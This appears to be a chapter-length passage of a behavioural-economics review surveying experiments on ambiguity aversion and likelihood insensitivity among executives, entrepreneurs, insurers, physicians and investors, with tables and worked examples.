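This task, unlike a matching probability, does not separate ambiguity attitude from risk attitude and belief, but comparing it with the risk tasks helps a little. Executives were more cautious than controls when choosing between a sure amount and a bet with known odds (p = 0.021), but equally cautious when the odds were unknown, which would make them slightly less averse to ambiguity itself. The difference in caution about known odds disappeared when the researchers allowed for income, education and family background, so this is weak evidence.

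The groups did differ in their responses to strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about other people's choices. Executives agreed to compete against three rivals when the safe rate had fallen to about ¥24.50 an answer, while controls agreed only when it had fallen to about ¥21. The raw difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.082), but it is significant at the 5% level once the regressions include background characteristics. There was no clear difference against a single rival. In the trust task, executives relied on the stranger until the lottery offered about a 41% chance of the large prize, compared with 38% for controls. This difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.012).

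Overconfidence explains part of students' excess entry into skill contests, but it does not seem to explain the executives' willingness to compete. On average, executives expected 48.1% of other people to beat them in the quiz with three rivals, and controls expected 48.9%. Holm and colleagues conclude that executives like competition for its own sake. They attribute the trust result to beliefs, because executives expected slightly more kindness from a stranger than controls did. The executives' greater acceptance of strategic uncertainty may therefore have different causes in the two tasks.

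### Entrepreneurs, managers and employees in the Netherlands

The Chinese executives differed from the control group in much more than their jobs. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) made a closer comparison, between 910 Dutch entrepreneurs and 397 managers of similar age, education and income. It also included 981 other employees. The entrepreneurs helped run a firm in which they held at least 5% of the shares, and 82% had founded the firm. Everyone took part online in late 2013.

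The ambiguity task used two urns. The known urn held 50 red and 50 black balls and paid €300 if a red ball was drawn. The unknown urn, whose mix was not disclosed, also paid on red, but its prize rose from €250 to €475 over ten choices. An ambiguity-neutral person who thinks red and black equally likely should choose the known urn two or three times, switching by the time the unknown urn's prize passes €300. On average, participants chose the known urn nearly six times. Someone who chose it exactly six times turned down a chance at €375 from the unknown urn but accepted a chance at €400.

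The other paid tasks measured risk aversion and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In the risk task, participants chose between a 50% chance of €300 and sure amounts from €25 to €250. In the loss task, they accepted or refused a gamble with an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10. They also rated their own willingness to take risks. Higher numbers in the table mean more aversion.

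| | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of risk aversion (0 to 10) | 3.10 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Risk task, safe choices out of 10 | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 |
| Loss task, gambles refused out of 10 | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 |
| Ambiguity task, known urn chosen out of 10 | 5.88 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

Entrepreneurs described themselves as the boldest group, but they did not differ significantly from managers in the paid risk task. Contrary to the popular image, both groups were slightly more averse to ambiguity than employees were, though this difference disappeared after adjustment for education, experience and income. Entrepreneurs and managers had almost the same average ambiguity aversion. The sample is large enough that the prizes the two groups would demand from the unknown urn probably differ by no more than about €11 on average.

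Only lower loss aversion set entrepreneurs apart from both other groups. In an earlier version of the paper, Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014), *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*, entrepreneurs on average weighed a loss of €1 like a gain of €1.11, compared with €1.18 for managers and €1.23 for employees. Losing a few euros hardly matters to a business owner, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 1,931 people. Part of it compared the price at which people would sell a bread tray with the price they would pay for one, and the gap was smallest for entrepreneurs.

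Across the whole sample, people's ratings of themselves as risk takers were related to all three paid measures, so people who call themselves risk takers seem to mean several things at once. Among entrepreneurs, however, the 2014 version found no reliable link between these self-ratings and ambiguity aversion. A founder's claim to love risk is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to unknown odds.

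The ambiguity scores probably exaggerate everyone's aversion. Participants could not choose the winning colour, and about 30% never picked the unknown urn, perhaps because some suspected the researchers of filling it with black balls. The prize also changed from row to row, so the scores depend partly on how much participants valued extra money, a problem that matching probabilities avoid. Someone who finds €400 hardly better than €300 would demand a high premium even without disliking ambiguity. These flaws would distort the comparison between groups only if entrepreneurs were more or less suspicious than managers, or valued extra money differently. The incentives were also weak. About one in 62 entrepreneurs and managers received money, and one in 196 employees, and nobody knew these odds in advance.

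### How executives play against other people

In Holm, Nee and Opper (2016), *Strategic Decisions*, 199 chief executives from Shanghai and Wenzhou played three games, each against another chief executive. The 200 controls lived in the same residential areas as the executives and played against other Chinese citizens. In every game, both players chose between two options without communicating:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns ¥250 if both cooperate and ¥100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets ¥400 and the other gets ¥50.
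- In Battle of the Sexes, the players need to choose differently. One who plays "hawk" against a "dove" earns ¥600 and the dove earns ¥400. If they make the same choice, both get nothing.
- In Chicken, a hawk earns ¥650 against a dove, who gets ¥150. Two doves earn ¥300 each and two hawks get nothing.

Participants also guessed what share of their group would choose each option, and could earn money for accurate guesses. Half of them read a business story with each game, and the table combines both halves.

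| | Executives who did this | Share executives expected | Controls who did this | Share controls expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 47% | 56% | 55% |
| Played hawk in Battle of the Sexes | 62% | 57% | 78% | 61% |
| Played hawk in Chicken | 52% | 52% | 72% | 55% |

Executives were more cooperative and less aggressive than controls in all three games. As a result, two randomly paired executives could expect to earn 9% to 57% more than two controls, depending on the game and how it was presented.

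Beliefs about opponents seem to account for much of the difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Executives expected less defection than controls did, and the two groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers adjusted for this. In the other games, executives were less aggressive than controls who held the same beliefs about opponents. Executives' guesses were also more accurate, with an average error of about 14 percentage points in each game, compared with 16 to 19 for controls.

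Executives may have been less hawkish because they knew they were facing other executives. But 43 of the controls described themselves as directors of enterprises, and they too were much less hawkish than the other controls, although all the controls had received the same instructions. The description of the opponent therefore can't explain the whole difference. These 43 were no better than the other controls at guessing what people in general would do, so executives may be accurate only when predicting other executives.

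Executives accepted more strategic uncertainty in the Prisoner's Dilemma but less in Chicken, so a general liking for it does not explain their choices. A player who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma risks getting ¥50, while defecting guarantees at least ¥100. In Chicken, a dove always gets at least ¥150, while a hawk may get nothing. The safer choice also earns less on average. If 52% of opponents play hawk, as executives expected, a hawk earns about ¥313 and a dove about ¥222. Caution would explain only the executives' play in Chicken. Holm and colleagues think that executives favour results that are good for both players, which would explain their behaviour in all three games.

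### Separating strategic uncertainty from risk and ambiguity

How someone values a game depends on what they expect the other player to do, how they feel about risk and how they feel about depending on another person. In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) developed a method to separate these three factors and tried it on 228 people in Berlin, 95% of them students.

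One of their games was a stag hunt, in which players do best by making the same choice. Option R pays €25 if the other player also picks R and €5 if not. Option L pays €20 if the other player also picks L and €15 if not. Each option is a bet on the other player's choice. Players picked an option and estimated how many of ten other participants would choose R. They then stated a certainty equivalent for each option, the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing it. Earlier in the session, they had done the same for lotteries with the same payoffs and known chances. If a player thought the other player was 80% likely to choose R, the researchers compared the game with a lottery with a known 80% chance. This removes the effects of belief and risk attitude.

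Any remaining difference could have two causes, which the researchers write as

value = (π + α)·u(high) + (1 − π − α)·u(low) − δ.

Here π is the player's stated probability of getting the higher payoff, and u is the value of money to them. Optimism, α, is weight on the higher payoff beyond what the stated belief justifies, and a negative α is pessimism. The last term, δ, is a dislike of depending on another person at all.

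Two certainty equivalents are enough to find both numbers, because the same event is good for one option and bad for the other. Fear that the other player won't choose R makes R less attractive and L more attractive, whereas a dislike of depending on someone else makes both less attractive. Take a player who values money in proportion to its amount and thinks the other player is 80% likely to choose R. With known chances, R would be worth 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = €21 and L would be worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 15 = €16. Suppose the player asks for only €18 to give up R in the game, and €15.50 to give up L. Then

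20α − δ = −3

−5α − δ = −0.5

and so α = −0.1 and δ = 1. This player treats an 80% chance of cooperation as if it were 70%, and dislikes depending on the other person as much as paying a fee of €1.

In the other game, two players each chose whether to enter a market. Entering paid €25 if the other player stayed out and €5 if both entered. Staying out paid €20 if the other player entered and €15 if neither did. Players also valued lotteries with unknown chances, so the researchers could compare strategic uncertainty with ordinary ambiguity.

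The median player was neutral both toward depending on someone else and toward ambiguity. The median of α, which measures optimism, was −0.07 in the stag hunt and 0.21 in the entry game. This means players worried too much that a partner in the stag hunt would not match their choice, and hoped too much that a rival in the entry game would do the opposite of what they did. About 80% of the players in the main analysis stayed out of the market, so the entry-game result is weak evidence about people who enter.

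Other experiments differ on the typical attitude to strategic uncertainty. Bruttel and colleagues cite work by Ben Greiner in which people paid a lot to avoid depending on a partner, and a study by Asen Ivanov in which 32% of participants liked strategic uncertainty and 22% disliked it. The Berlin method is also demanding, and the researchers dropped 102 of the 228 participants from their main analysis for inconsistent answers, such as asking for less to give up the option they preferred than to give up the one they had rejected. Including them weakened the optimism in the entry game and strengthened the pessimism in the stag hunt, but did not reverse either.

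The Chinese competition task did not collect this information. Executives who accepted three rivals might have liked the uncertainty, placed too much weight on winning or enjoyed the contest.

### Selection and survival

In paid tasks in China and the Netherlands, founders and chief executives did not differ from other people in their attitudes to ambiguity, though both samples were large enough to reveal a moderate difference. This is evidence against the idea that a taste for ambiguity makes people much more likely to start or lead a firm. The Dutch result also held for owners of incorporated firms, for owners with more employees than the median and for the 66 salaried chief executives among the managers, although 66 people is too few for a firm conclusion.

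Selection for other traits is more plausible. Lower loss aversion may lead people to start firms, or running a firm may make losses easier to bear, and Koudstaal and colleagues cannot tell which. In the first Chinese study, executives with more than 15 years in business answered much like those with less than five. Holm and colleagues infer from this that selection matters more than learning. But owners whose firms had failed were no longer there to be interviewed, so the two groups differ in more than experience.

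This survivorship problem could also hide a preference for ambiguity among people who start firms. Holm and colleagues note that the market may weed out people who take unnecessary risks, and their sample left out firms less than three years old. The Dutch study included younger firms, and its 347 entrepreneurs with firms up to five years old were no more favourable to ambiguity than managers or employees. This makes it less likely that business failures removed many ambiguity seekers, at least after the first year or two.

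Survival might have the opposite effect at the very top. Suppose that 1,000 people start firms and 100 of them are ambiguity seeking. These 100 make bolder bets, so most of them fail but a few succeed enormously. The numbers here are invented:

| | Other founders | Ambiguity-seeking founders | Share who are ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a firm | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Survive with a medium-sized firm | 450 | 20 | 4% |
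| Build a giant firm | 1 | 5 | 83% |

If 10% of the general population are ambiguity seekers, a researcher who sampled the medium-sized firms would find a slightly smaller share among their heads, and might conclude that business doesn't attract ambiguity seekers. Yet most heads of the giant firms would be ambiguity seekers. The Chinese and Dutch data neither show that this happens nor rule it out. The Chinese firms averaged about 130 employees. Among the Dutch entrepreneurs, 43% had at most one employee and only about 2% had more than 100.

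### Tasks outside the executives' own field

None of these tasks let executives use what they know about their own industry. The ambiguity tasks offered bets with unexplained odds, and the competition task was a trivia quiz. Given the competence effect, the same executives might be much more willing to make an ambiguous investment in their own industry.

Business language alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce this effect. The games study presented the Prisoner's Dilemma as a decision about recruiting trained workers and Chicken as entry into a market with limited room, but these stories made no significant difference to how people played. However, the stories came with a full list of payoffs, so a manager's experience gave little advantage. In an older experiment that the researchers cite, a realistic setting made managers and foremen in the Chinese textile industry play more strategically,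 but it didn't change how students played.

Like the bets in Paris and Berlin, the tasks also leave out unlikely gains. The Dutch participants had no reason to think red much less likely than black, and the Chinese participants had no information suggesting that the large prize was unlikely. The results therefore can't show whether executives share the general public's preference for ambiguity when gains are unlikely.

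## Hypothetical cases and interviews with insurers and managers

Hypothetical cases can test how professionals treat uncertainties in their own work. Each case usually has two versions with the same best estimate of a probability. Experts agree on the estimate in one version, but it is vague or disputed in the other, so a difference in the answers is probably due to ambiguity.

Insurers suit this method well because their job is to price possible losses. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 to cover a $100,000 loss that everyone agrees is 1% likely, and $1,500 when the 1% is only a rough guess. This insurer treats a vague 1% like a known 1.5%. The higher price indicates ambiguity aversion here because the insurer pays if the loss occurs.

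### Actuaries pricing a warranty

In 1989, Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther published experiments in which actuaries and other economically sophisticated people priced insurance as companies and as customers. In both roles, they were averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses. The aversion weakened as losses became more likely, and customers preferred ambiguity when a loss was very likely. Companies were more averse than customers.

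Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, looked more closely at how actuaries set prices, using answers from 463 North American actuaries with an average of about 14 years of experience. Each imagined advising a computer manufacturer on a one-year warranty for a component that cost $100 to repair. In the precise version, experts had tested the component and agreed on the chance of a fault. In the ambiguous version, the experts disagreed, and the actuary had a best estimate but no confidence in it. The researchers also varied whether faults would strike computers at random or, because of a manufacturing flaw, affect all of them or none.

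The table shows approximate median prices for 100,000 computers, converted from figures in Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*.

| Chance of a fault | Expected cost per computer | Random faults, experts agree | Random faults, experts disagree | All or none, experts agree | All or none, experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
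| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25 |

Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the individual prices are unreliable, but ambiguity raised the price in all six comparisons. The percentage increase was largest for the least likely faults. With random faults, the median price rose by a factor of about 4.5 when the probability of a fault was 0.1%, 1.9 when it was 1% and 1.25 when it was 10%.

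For random faults, ordinary risk aversion could explain some of this. Hogarth and Kunreuther give the example of two policies that each pay $1 if a loss occurs. For one, everyone agrees that the chance of a loss is 20%. For the other, one expert says 10% and an equally credible expert says 30%.

| | No claims | One claim | Two claims | Average cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | $0.40 | 0.32 |
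| Experts say 10% and 30% | 65% | 30% | 5% | $0.40 | 0.34 |

The average cost is the same, but claims on both policies are more likely when the experts disagree, because both are riskier if the pessimist is right. A risk-averse company would therefore charge more even if it didn't care about ambiguity as such.

This reason doesn't apply when either every computer fails or none does. There are then only two possible outcomes, and the chance of the bad one is 20% whether the experts agree or disagree, so a company that averages their estimates should charge the same price in both cases, however risk averse it is. But the actuaries generally quoted higher prices when the experts disagreed; the expected cost made up only 36% of the price on average, compared with 60% when the experts agreed. Six other actuaries refused to quote any price, and five of them had received the version with all-or-none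 faults and disagreeing experts.

Beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation because, as Heath and Tversky found, people may expect later estimates of an uncertain small risk to be higher. Hogarth and Kunreuther tried to prevent this by telling actuaries that the stated probability was their own best estimate, but couldn't make the actuaries believe it.

Seventy actuaries explained their reasoning in notes on the questionnaire. They typically started from the expected loss. Twenty charged exactly that amount, 15 multiplied it by a factor for uncertainty, five used a formula based on the spread of possible losses, and 30 raised it without explaining how. One actuary priced a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss at $35,000 when the probability was precise and at $43,750 when it was ambiguous, noting a "conf factor" of 1.25. Another added about 45% to the expected loss when the ambiguous probability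 was 1%, but only 25% when it was 65%. These adjustments look more like professional rules of thumb than a personal dislike of unknown odds.

### Underwriters and reinsurers

An actuary recommends a price, but an underwriter decides whether to offer the policy and what to charge. Kunreuther and colleagues received 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 American companies. The cases involved a loss of about $1 million with a best estimate of 1%, so the expected loss was $10,000. For an underground tank that might leak toxic chemicals, the average answers implied these premiums:

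| | Size of loss known | Size of loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree on the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

When the loss was known, disagreement raised the premium from $17,500 to $27,000, a factor of about 1.5. Underwriters charged well above the expected loss even when nothing was ambiguous, so dividing the $27,000 by the expected loss, which gives 2.7, would greatly exaggerate the effect of ambiguity. For earthquake damage to a factory, disagreement raised the premium by only about a fifth.

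The same researchers surveyed underwriters at reinsurance companies, which insure other insurers. The underwriters also charged more under ambiguity, but only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, so the researchers added interviews. Reinsurers said they would probably still insure an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, though perhaps at a higher price. They would tend to refuse at any price if they thought they lacked an important piece of information or couldn't tell how good their information was.

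Refusing makes sense if the company that wants the cover might know more than the reinsurer. The same suspicion may put people off Ellsberg's unknown container. Because insurers who refuse don't quote a premium, average premiums understate how strongly insurers avoid some kinds of ambiguity.

### Disagreement between experts

Experts may agree that a probability lies within a range, which researchers call imprecise ambiguity, or give precise figures that contradict each other, which researchers call conflict ambiguity. Laure Cabantous compared the two in a survey of 78 French actuaries, published in 2007. The actuaries charged more under both kinds of ambiguity than under a precise probability, and the most under conflict ambiguity.

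In 2011, Cabantous, Denis Hilton, Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan reported a similar experiment with 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two thirds of them actuaries. The participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost $100,000 per damaged home. Two firms that model such risks either agreed on a 1% chance of damage, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or gave conflicting estimates of 0.5% and 2%. The table shows one-year premiums per home. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers.

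| | Agreed on 1% | Agreed on a range | Conflicting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, average | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood, average | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane, average | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three, average | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All three, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

For the three hazards combined, the premium ratio is 1,668/1,281 ≈ 1.30 for conflict and about 1.25 for imprecision. The researchers interpret both increases as ambiguity aversion. They used 1% as the precise estimate because 0.5% is half of it and 2% is double, but the ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%. An ambiguity-neutral insurer who gave both figures equal weight would therefore also charge about 25% more than for an agreed 1%, which accounts for all of the increase for imprecision and most of the increase for conflict.

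The researchers saw this problem and repeated their analysis with 1.25% as the benchmark. The amount charged above the expected loss was still significantly higher under ambiguity for one-year contracts, but not for 20-year ones. The median premiums are better evidence of aversion, because $1,500 and $1,925 are both well above $1,250. The median for conflict is also close to $2,000, the expected loss if the more pessimistic firm is right, so many insurers seem to have given most weight to the worse estimate.

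The American data did not confirm that insurers dislike conflict more than imprecision. Premiums were slightly higher for conflict overall, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.45), and for fire they were lower (p = 0.049). In the bets at the Paris climate conference, people avoided the urn with conflicting experts about as often as the one with an unknown mix. It therefore seems safest to treat conflict as an ordinary form of ambiguity that some groups dislike more than others do.

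How people interpret a disagreement seems to depend on what they expect from experts in that field. For house fires, on which insurers have plenty of data, 72% of those who saw conflicting estimates found them unusual, and 44% thought that at least one firm had done poor work. Among those who saw agreement, both figures were 15%. For hurricanes, where forecasts depend on the choice of climate model, 52% of those who saw the firms agree on a precise figure found it unusual, slightly more than the share who found conflict unusual. These percentages are rough because each case had only 25 to 30 answers, but they suggest that people used to disputes between experts may be more suspicious of agreement.

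### Business reasons to charge more

An insurance company has reasons to charge more for ambiguous risks even if nobody involved dislikes ambiguity. Dietz and Walker (2017) modelled an insurer that maximises profit but must keep its chance of ruin low enough to survive. In their model, a more ambiguous set of policies can require more capital, because experts' estimates of the chance of ruin cover a wider range.

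An invented example shows how large this effect can be. An insurer's rule is to accept at most a 1% chance of ruin, and one policy could cost it $1 million that it doesn't have. If experts agree that the chance of a claim is 0.8%, the insurer can take the policy without raising capital, and its expected loss is $8,000. If one expert says 0.5% and another says 1.1%, the average is still 0.8%, but a board that goes by the highest estimate must raise about $1 million. At a cost of 5% a year, this adds about $50,000 to the premium, even if every board member is neutral toward ambiguity.

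Competition provides another reason. When several insurers estimate the same risk, the one that underestimates it most tends to offer the lowest price and win the customers. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite Jeryl Mumpower's argument that insurers should add a margin to guard against this "winner's curse", and a larger one when their estimates are less reliable.

If a company becomes insolvent, its managers' careers may suffer, and unlike shareholders, managers can't spread this risk over many companies. One actuary who commented on the warranty case worried about the reactions of directors, stockholders, regulators and the trade press. Regulators may examine a company more closely if the ratio of its premiums to its surplus funds rises above three. Underwriters may not realise that the actuary has already allowed for ambiguity, and so add a second adjustment. If each adds 50%, the price rises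 by 125%.

The surveys asked for "pure" premiums, which should have excluded many of these costs. But professionals may not be able to set aside their work habits when they answer a questionnaire. Several actuaries complained that the cases didn't state how much the company could afford to lose, and Kunreuther and colleagues suspect that underwriters had their companies' other policies in mind. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a response to that article, likewise stresses the organisational and institutional setting in which managers take risks.

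The paid card bets are therefore better evidence of the actuaries' personal preferences, since no solvency rule applied to the bets. But the pricing studies may be a better guide to what an insurance company would do. The difference matters for predictions about other industries, because executives who leave insurance may keep their preference for known odds but are no longer bound by an insurer's solvency rule. A young technology company whose investors expect most of their ventures to fail has no similar reason to avoid an ambiguous risk of ruin.

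### Fear of unlikely losses and hope about likely ones

Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth developed a model that predicts when people will avoid ambiguity about a loss and when they will prefer it. Hogarth (1988), in *Ambiguity and Competitive Decision Making*, explains the reasoning. A person starts from some estimate p, such as one from an expert, and then imagines higher and lower values. If p is small, there is more room above it than below, so the imagined values pull the estimate up. If p is large, they pull it down. The result is

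S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β).

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures how ambiguous the estimate seems, and β reflects how much weight the person gives to higher values relative to lower ones. With β = 1, the weights are equal and the formula becomes S(p) = θ + (1 − 2θ)p. This is the straight line from the first section, with an insensitivity index of 2θ and an aversion index of zero. A cautious person who faces a loss gives more weight to the higher values, so β is above 1.

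With θ = 0.1 and β = 2, for example, the person treats an ambiguous 1% chance of a loss like a known 10.9%, an ambiguous 50% like 52.5%, and an ambiguous 90% like 82.9%. The person switches from avoiding ambiguity to preferring it when the chance of a loss rises above about 62%, where 1 − p − p² = 0.

The 10.9% figure happens to match the price of about $11 that the median actuary charged for all-or-none faults with a disputed 1% chance. But at 0.1%, the same parameters give a price of about $10, ten times what the median actuary charged. Like the straight line, this formula exaggerates the effect of ambiguity on very small chances.

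Kip Viscusi and Harrell Chesson (1999) asked 266 business owners and managers to consider hypothetical risks of storm damage from climate change. When damage was unlikely, people preferred a precise probability to an ambiguous one, because ambiguity mostly made them fear that the true chance might be higher. When damage was likely, they preferred the ambiguous probability, because it made them hope that the true chance might be lower. The preference switched somewhere between a 30% and a 70% chance of damage per decade, with a best estimate of about 50%.

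This fits the fourfold pattern for unlikely losses, where the German experiment had left it in doubt. It doesn't quite fit for even-chance losses, because a turning point near 50% means people had roughly no preference there, much as in the American survey. In both studies, people seem to have responded to ambiguity about losses mainly through insensitivity, with little general liking or dislike of it.

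Chesson and Viscusi (2003), in *Commonalities in time and ambiguity aversion for long-term risks*, found that many business owners and managers disliked uncertainty about when an outcome would occur, and that those who did tended to be more averse to ambiguous probabilities of storm damage. Someone planning for a new technology is usually uncertain about both timing and probability.

### Targets and the refusal to call it gambling

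A company can make the same result a gain or a loss by changing the target. Joanna Ho, Robin Keller and Pamela Keltyka (2002) tested whether this affects ambiguity attitudes in two experiments with 79 business students, who acted as managers judged against a benchmark. Students tended to avoid ambiguity when the options put them above the benchmark and to prefer it when the options put them below. Real managers might respond more strongly, because they can lose a bonus or a job if they miss a target, or less strongly, because they have to defend their choice.

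James March and Zur Shapira also gave targets a central place in a 1987 article about how managers see risk, which drew partly on Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives. Of these executives, 80% said they considered only the bad outcomes when they thought about risk. They paid little attention to estimates of probability and much more to how much they could lose. They also insisted that taking risks in business was different from gambling because they could improve their odds by using their skill, gathering information or changing the plan along the way.

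This is similar to the competence effect, but it is also a factual claim. An executive who says that a venture isn't a gamble may like ambiguity, or may believe that good management will raise the chance of success. The interviews don't show which is true. They do suggest why a forecast might not change an executive's mind. An executive who hears that 10% of such ventures succeed may think the figure describes other managers.

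People who run large companies have mostly seen their past risks turn out well, which makes it easier to remember those risks as good judgement. March and Shapira noted that people tend to call a risk "gambling" after it has turned out badly.

Kunreuther and colleagues report that March and Shapira expect reference points such as targets and survival limits to matter most when probabilities are vague. An executive can ask whether the company would survive if a venture failed, and whether success would meet the target, without knowing how likely either outcome is. Anyone who decides this way would give the same answer whether the chance was one in ten or one in a hundred, which is the most extreme form of likelihood insensitivity.

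## Attitudes to real events among physicians, investors and traders

A smaller group of studies combines the realistic risks of the pricing studies with the real payments of the ball and card bets, by letting people bet on share prices, disease counts or the weather. The pricing studies paid professionals nothing for their answers, and the ball and card bets were on uncertainties that professionals don't face at work.

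People may treat real events differently from balls drawn from a container, partly because they feel competent to judge real events or trust that nobody has rigged them, and partly because more about them is unknown. In Ellsberg's container, the only unknown is how many of the 100 balls are red, but next month's share price depends on things that most investors couldn't list. This could make it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones, whatever a person feels about ambiguity.

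With real events, however, researchers no longer know what people believe. Several of these studies therefore use sets of three events, as in the Amsterdam stock-index experiment in the first section, so that beliefs cancel out and researchers can calculate the same two indexes for aversion and insensitivity.

### Physicians early in the COVID-19 pandemic

*Are physicians rational under ambiguity?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 127 physicians and 130 non-physicians in the United States between 6 and 16 April 2020, when little was known about COVID-19. A survey company recruited both groups online and phoned the physicians' employers to confirm that they were physicians.

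One set of bets was on whether the number of new COVID-19 cases confirmed in the country on a future day would fall by more than 5% from the day before, rise by more than 10%, or do neither. The other set was on whether the Dow Jones share index would fall by more than 3.5% in a day, rise by more than 3%, or do neither. Participants gave six matching probabilities for each set and played one randomly chosen decision for $10. Because online participants couldn't watch a die roll, the researchers announced in advance that a random number published by a US government agency on 22 April would settle the draws.

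The researchers' estimates, before adjustment for differences such as income and education, imply these averages:

| | Physicians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion, share index | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Aversion, COVID-19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Insensitivity, share index | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| Insensitivity, COVID-19 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Both groups were modestly averse to ambiguity, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Both were also extremely insensitive to changes in likelihood. An ambiguity-neutral person's matching probability rises by 33 percentage points on average when a bet covers two of the three outcomes instead of one. The physicians' matching probabilities rose by about seven points. The other group valued a bet on two outcomes of the share index no more than a bet on one.

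Taken literally, the physicians' indexes for COVID-19 imply that they treated an event they thought 10% likely as if it had a known 33% chance, and one they thought 90% likely as if it had a known 50% chance. Some of this insensitivity is probably inattention. Participants answered with choice lists, and someone who always switches in the middle of the list gets an insensitivity index of 1 even if they have no attitude to ambiguity. The $10 prize was also small, equal to about ten minutes' income for the average physician in the sample.

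Physicians were clearly less insensitive than other people about the share index, and adjusting for education, income and other characteristics did not remove the gap. The adjustment can do little to account for education, however, because 83% of the physicians had doctorates but only about eight of the other participants did. For COVID-19 the gap was small and not significant, because the physicians were about as insensitive about the disease as about shares, while the others were less insensitive about the disease, perhaps because it was so heavily covered in the news.

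Gao and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that physicians handle this uncertainty no better than the public, even in their own field. The gap was 0.24 for shares and 0.07 for COVID-19, but the difference between these two figures is not statistically significant, so physicians may have kept some of their advantage. Daily case counts also depend on testing and reporting as much as on medicine, and the researchers could not restrict the sample to infectious disease specialists. A cardiologist may have had little reason to feel expert about next week's count. The results are even weaker evidence of how physicians judge the treatments they prescribe every day.

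Physicians in the experiment bet for themselves, with no patient to reassure and no risk of a malpractice claim. The results therefore reflect their own attitudes more directly than their medical decisions would, but are less useful for predicting those decisions.

### Dutch investors and what they own

In spring 2018, four economists offered 295 investors from a representative Dutch household panel similar bets with prizes of €15. The bets were on the one-month returns of four investments. One investment was a share in a company that the investor had named as familiar. The 45% who could not name one answered questions about Philips instead.

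| Investment | Aversion | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar company | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Amsterdam share index | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| World share index | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.84 |

About 58% of the investors were ambiguity averse, 30% were ambiguity seeking and 12% were close to neutral. On average they were no more averse to ambiguity about Bitcoin than about the Amsterdam index, although Bitcoin is among the hardest financial assets to predict.

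People who were strongly averse to ambiguity about one investment tended to be averse about the others, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.74. Insensitivity was less consistent across investments, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.55 even after the researchers dropped index values below 0 or above 1, many of which probably reflect mistakes.

Among the 126 investors in the earlier Dutch survey on coloured balls, the average aversion index was 0.14, not far from the figures in the table. But their average insensitivity index was only 0.35, about half the level for real investments (0.64 to 0.75 without the extreme values). People therefore seem to dislike ambiguity about equally in both settings, and to find it much harder to distinguish between likelihoods when the events are real. However, the ball survey presented one choice at a time, while the investor survey used lists, and the lists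 may have raised insensitivity.

The researchers also asked investors what they owned. Those who were more insensitive about an investment were less likely to hold it. Moving from 0 to 1 on the insensitivity index lowered the chance of ownership by about four percentage points, or 13 after correcting for noisy answers. Adjusting for financial knowledge and other characteristics weakened the link. Aversion predicted ownership less reliably.

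These results are based on very few owners. About 30% of the investors held the familiar share, but only 2.4% (about seven people) held cryptocurrency and 1.4% (about four) held a fund that tracks the world index. When the researchers analysed each investment separately, insensitivity predicted ownership of the two rare investments but not of the familiar share. A link between aversion and not owning Bitcoin is also based on very few owners. The direction of cause is uncertain too, since people who own an investment have a reason to follow its price and may learn to judge it better.

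### Share prices and winter temperatures

A much larger study provides better evidence on the stability of attitudes and on portfolios. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, followed 2,177 Dutch people who made financial decisions for their households. Between November 2018 and May 2021, participants bet up to six times on the Amsterdam index, with prizes of €20. In one round they also bet on how warm the coming winter would be compared with the previous five.

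The average answers show both ambiguity aversion and insensitivity. One bet paid if €1,000 invested in the index grew to more than €1,100 within six months. This had happened in 24% of past periods, and participants on average guessed a 31% chance, but they valued the bet as much as one with a known 36% chance of winning. They valued the opposite bet, that the investment would not grow that much, as much as one with a known 52% chance. The two figures add up to 88%, and the 12-point shortfall from 100% reflects ambiguity aversion. Participants also apparently overvalued the less likely side, which is consistent with insensitivity.

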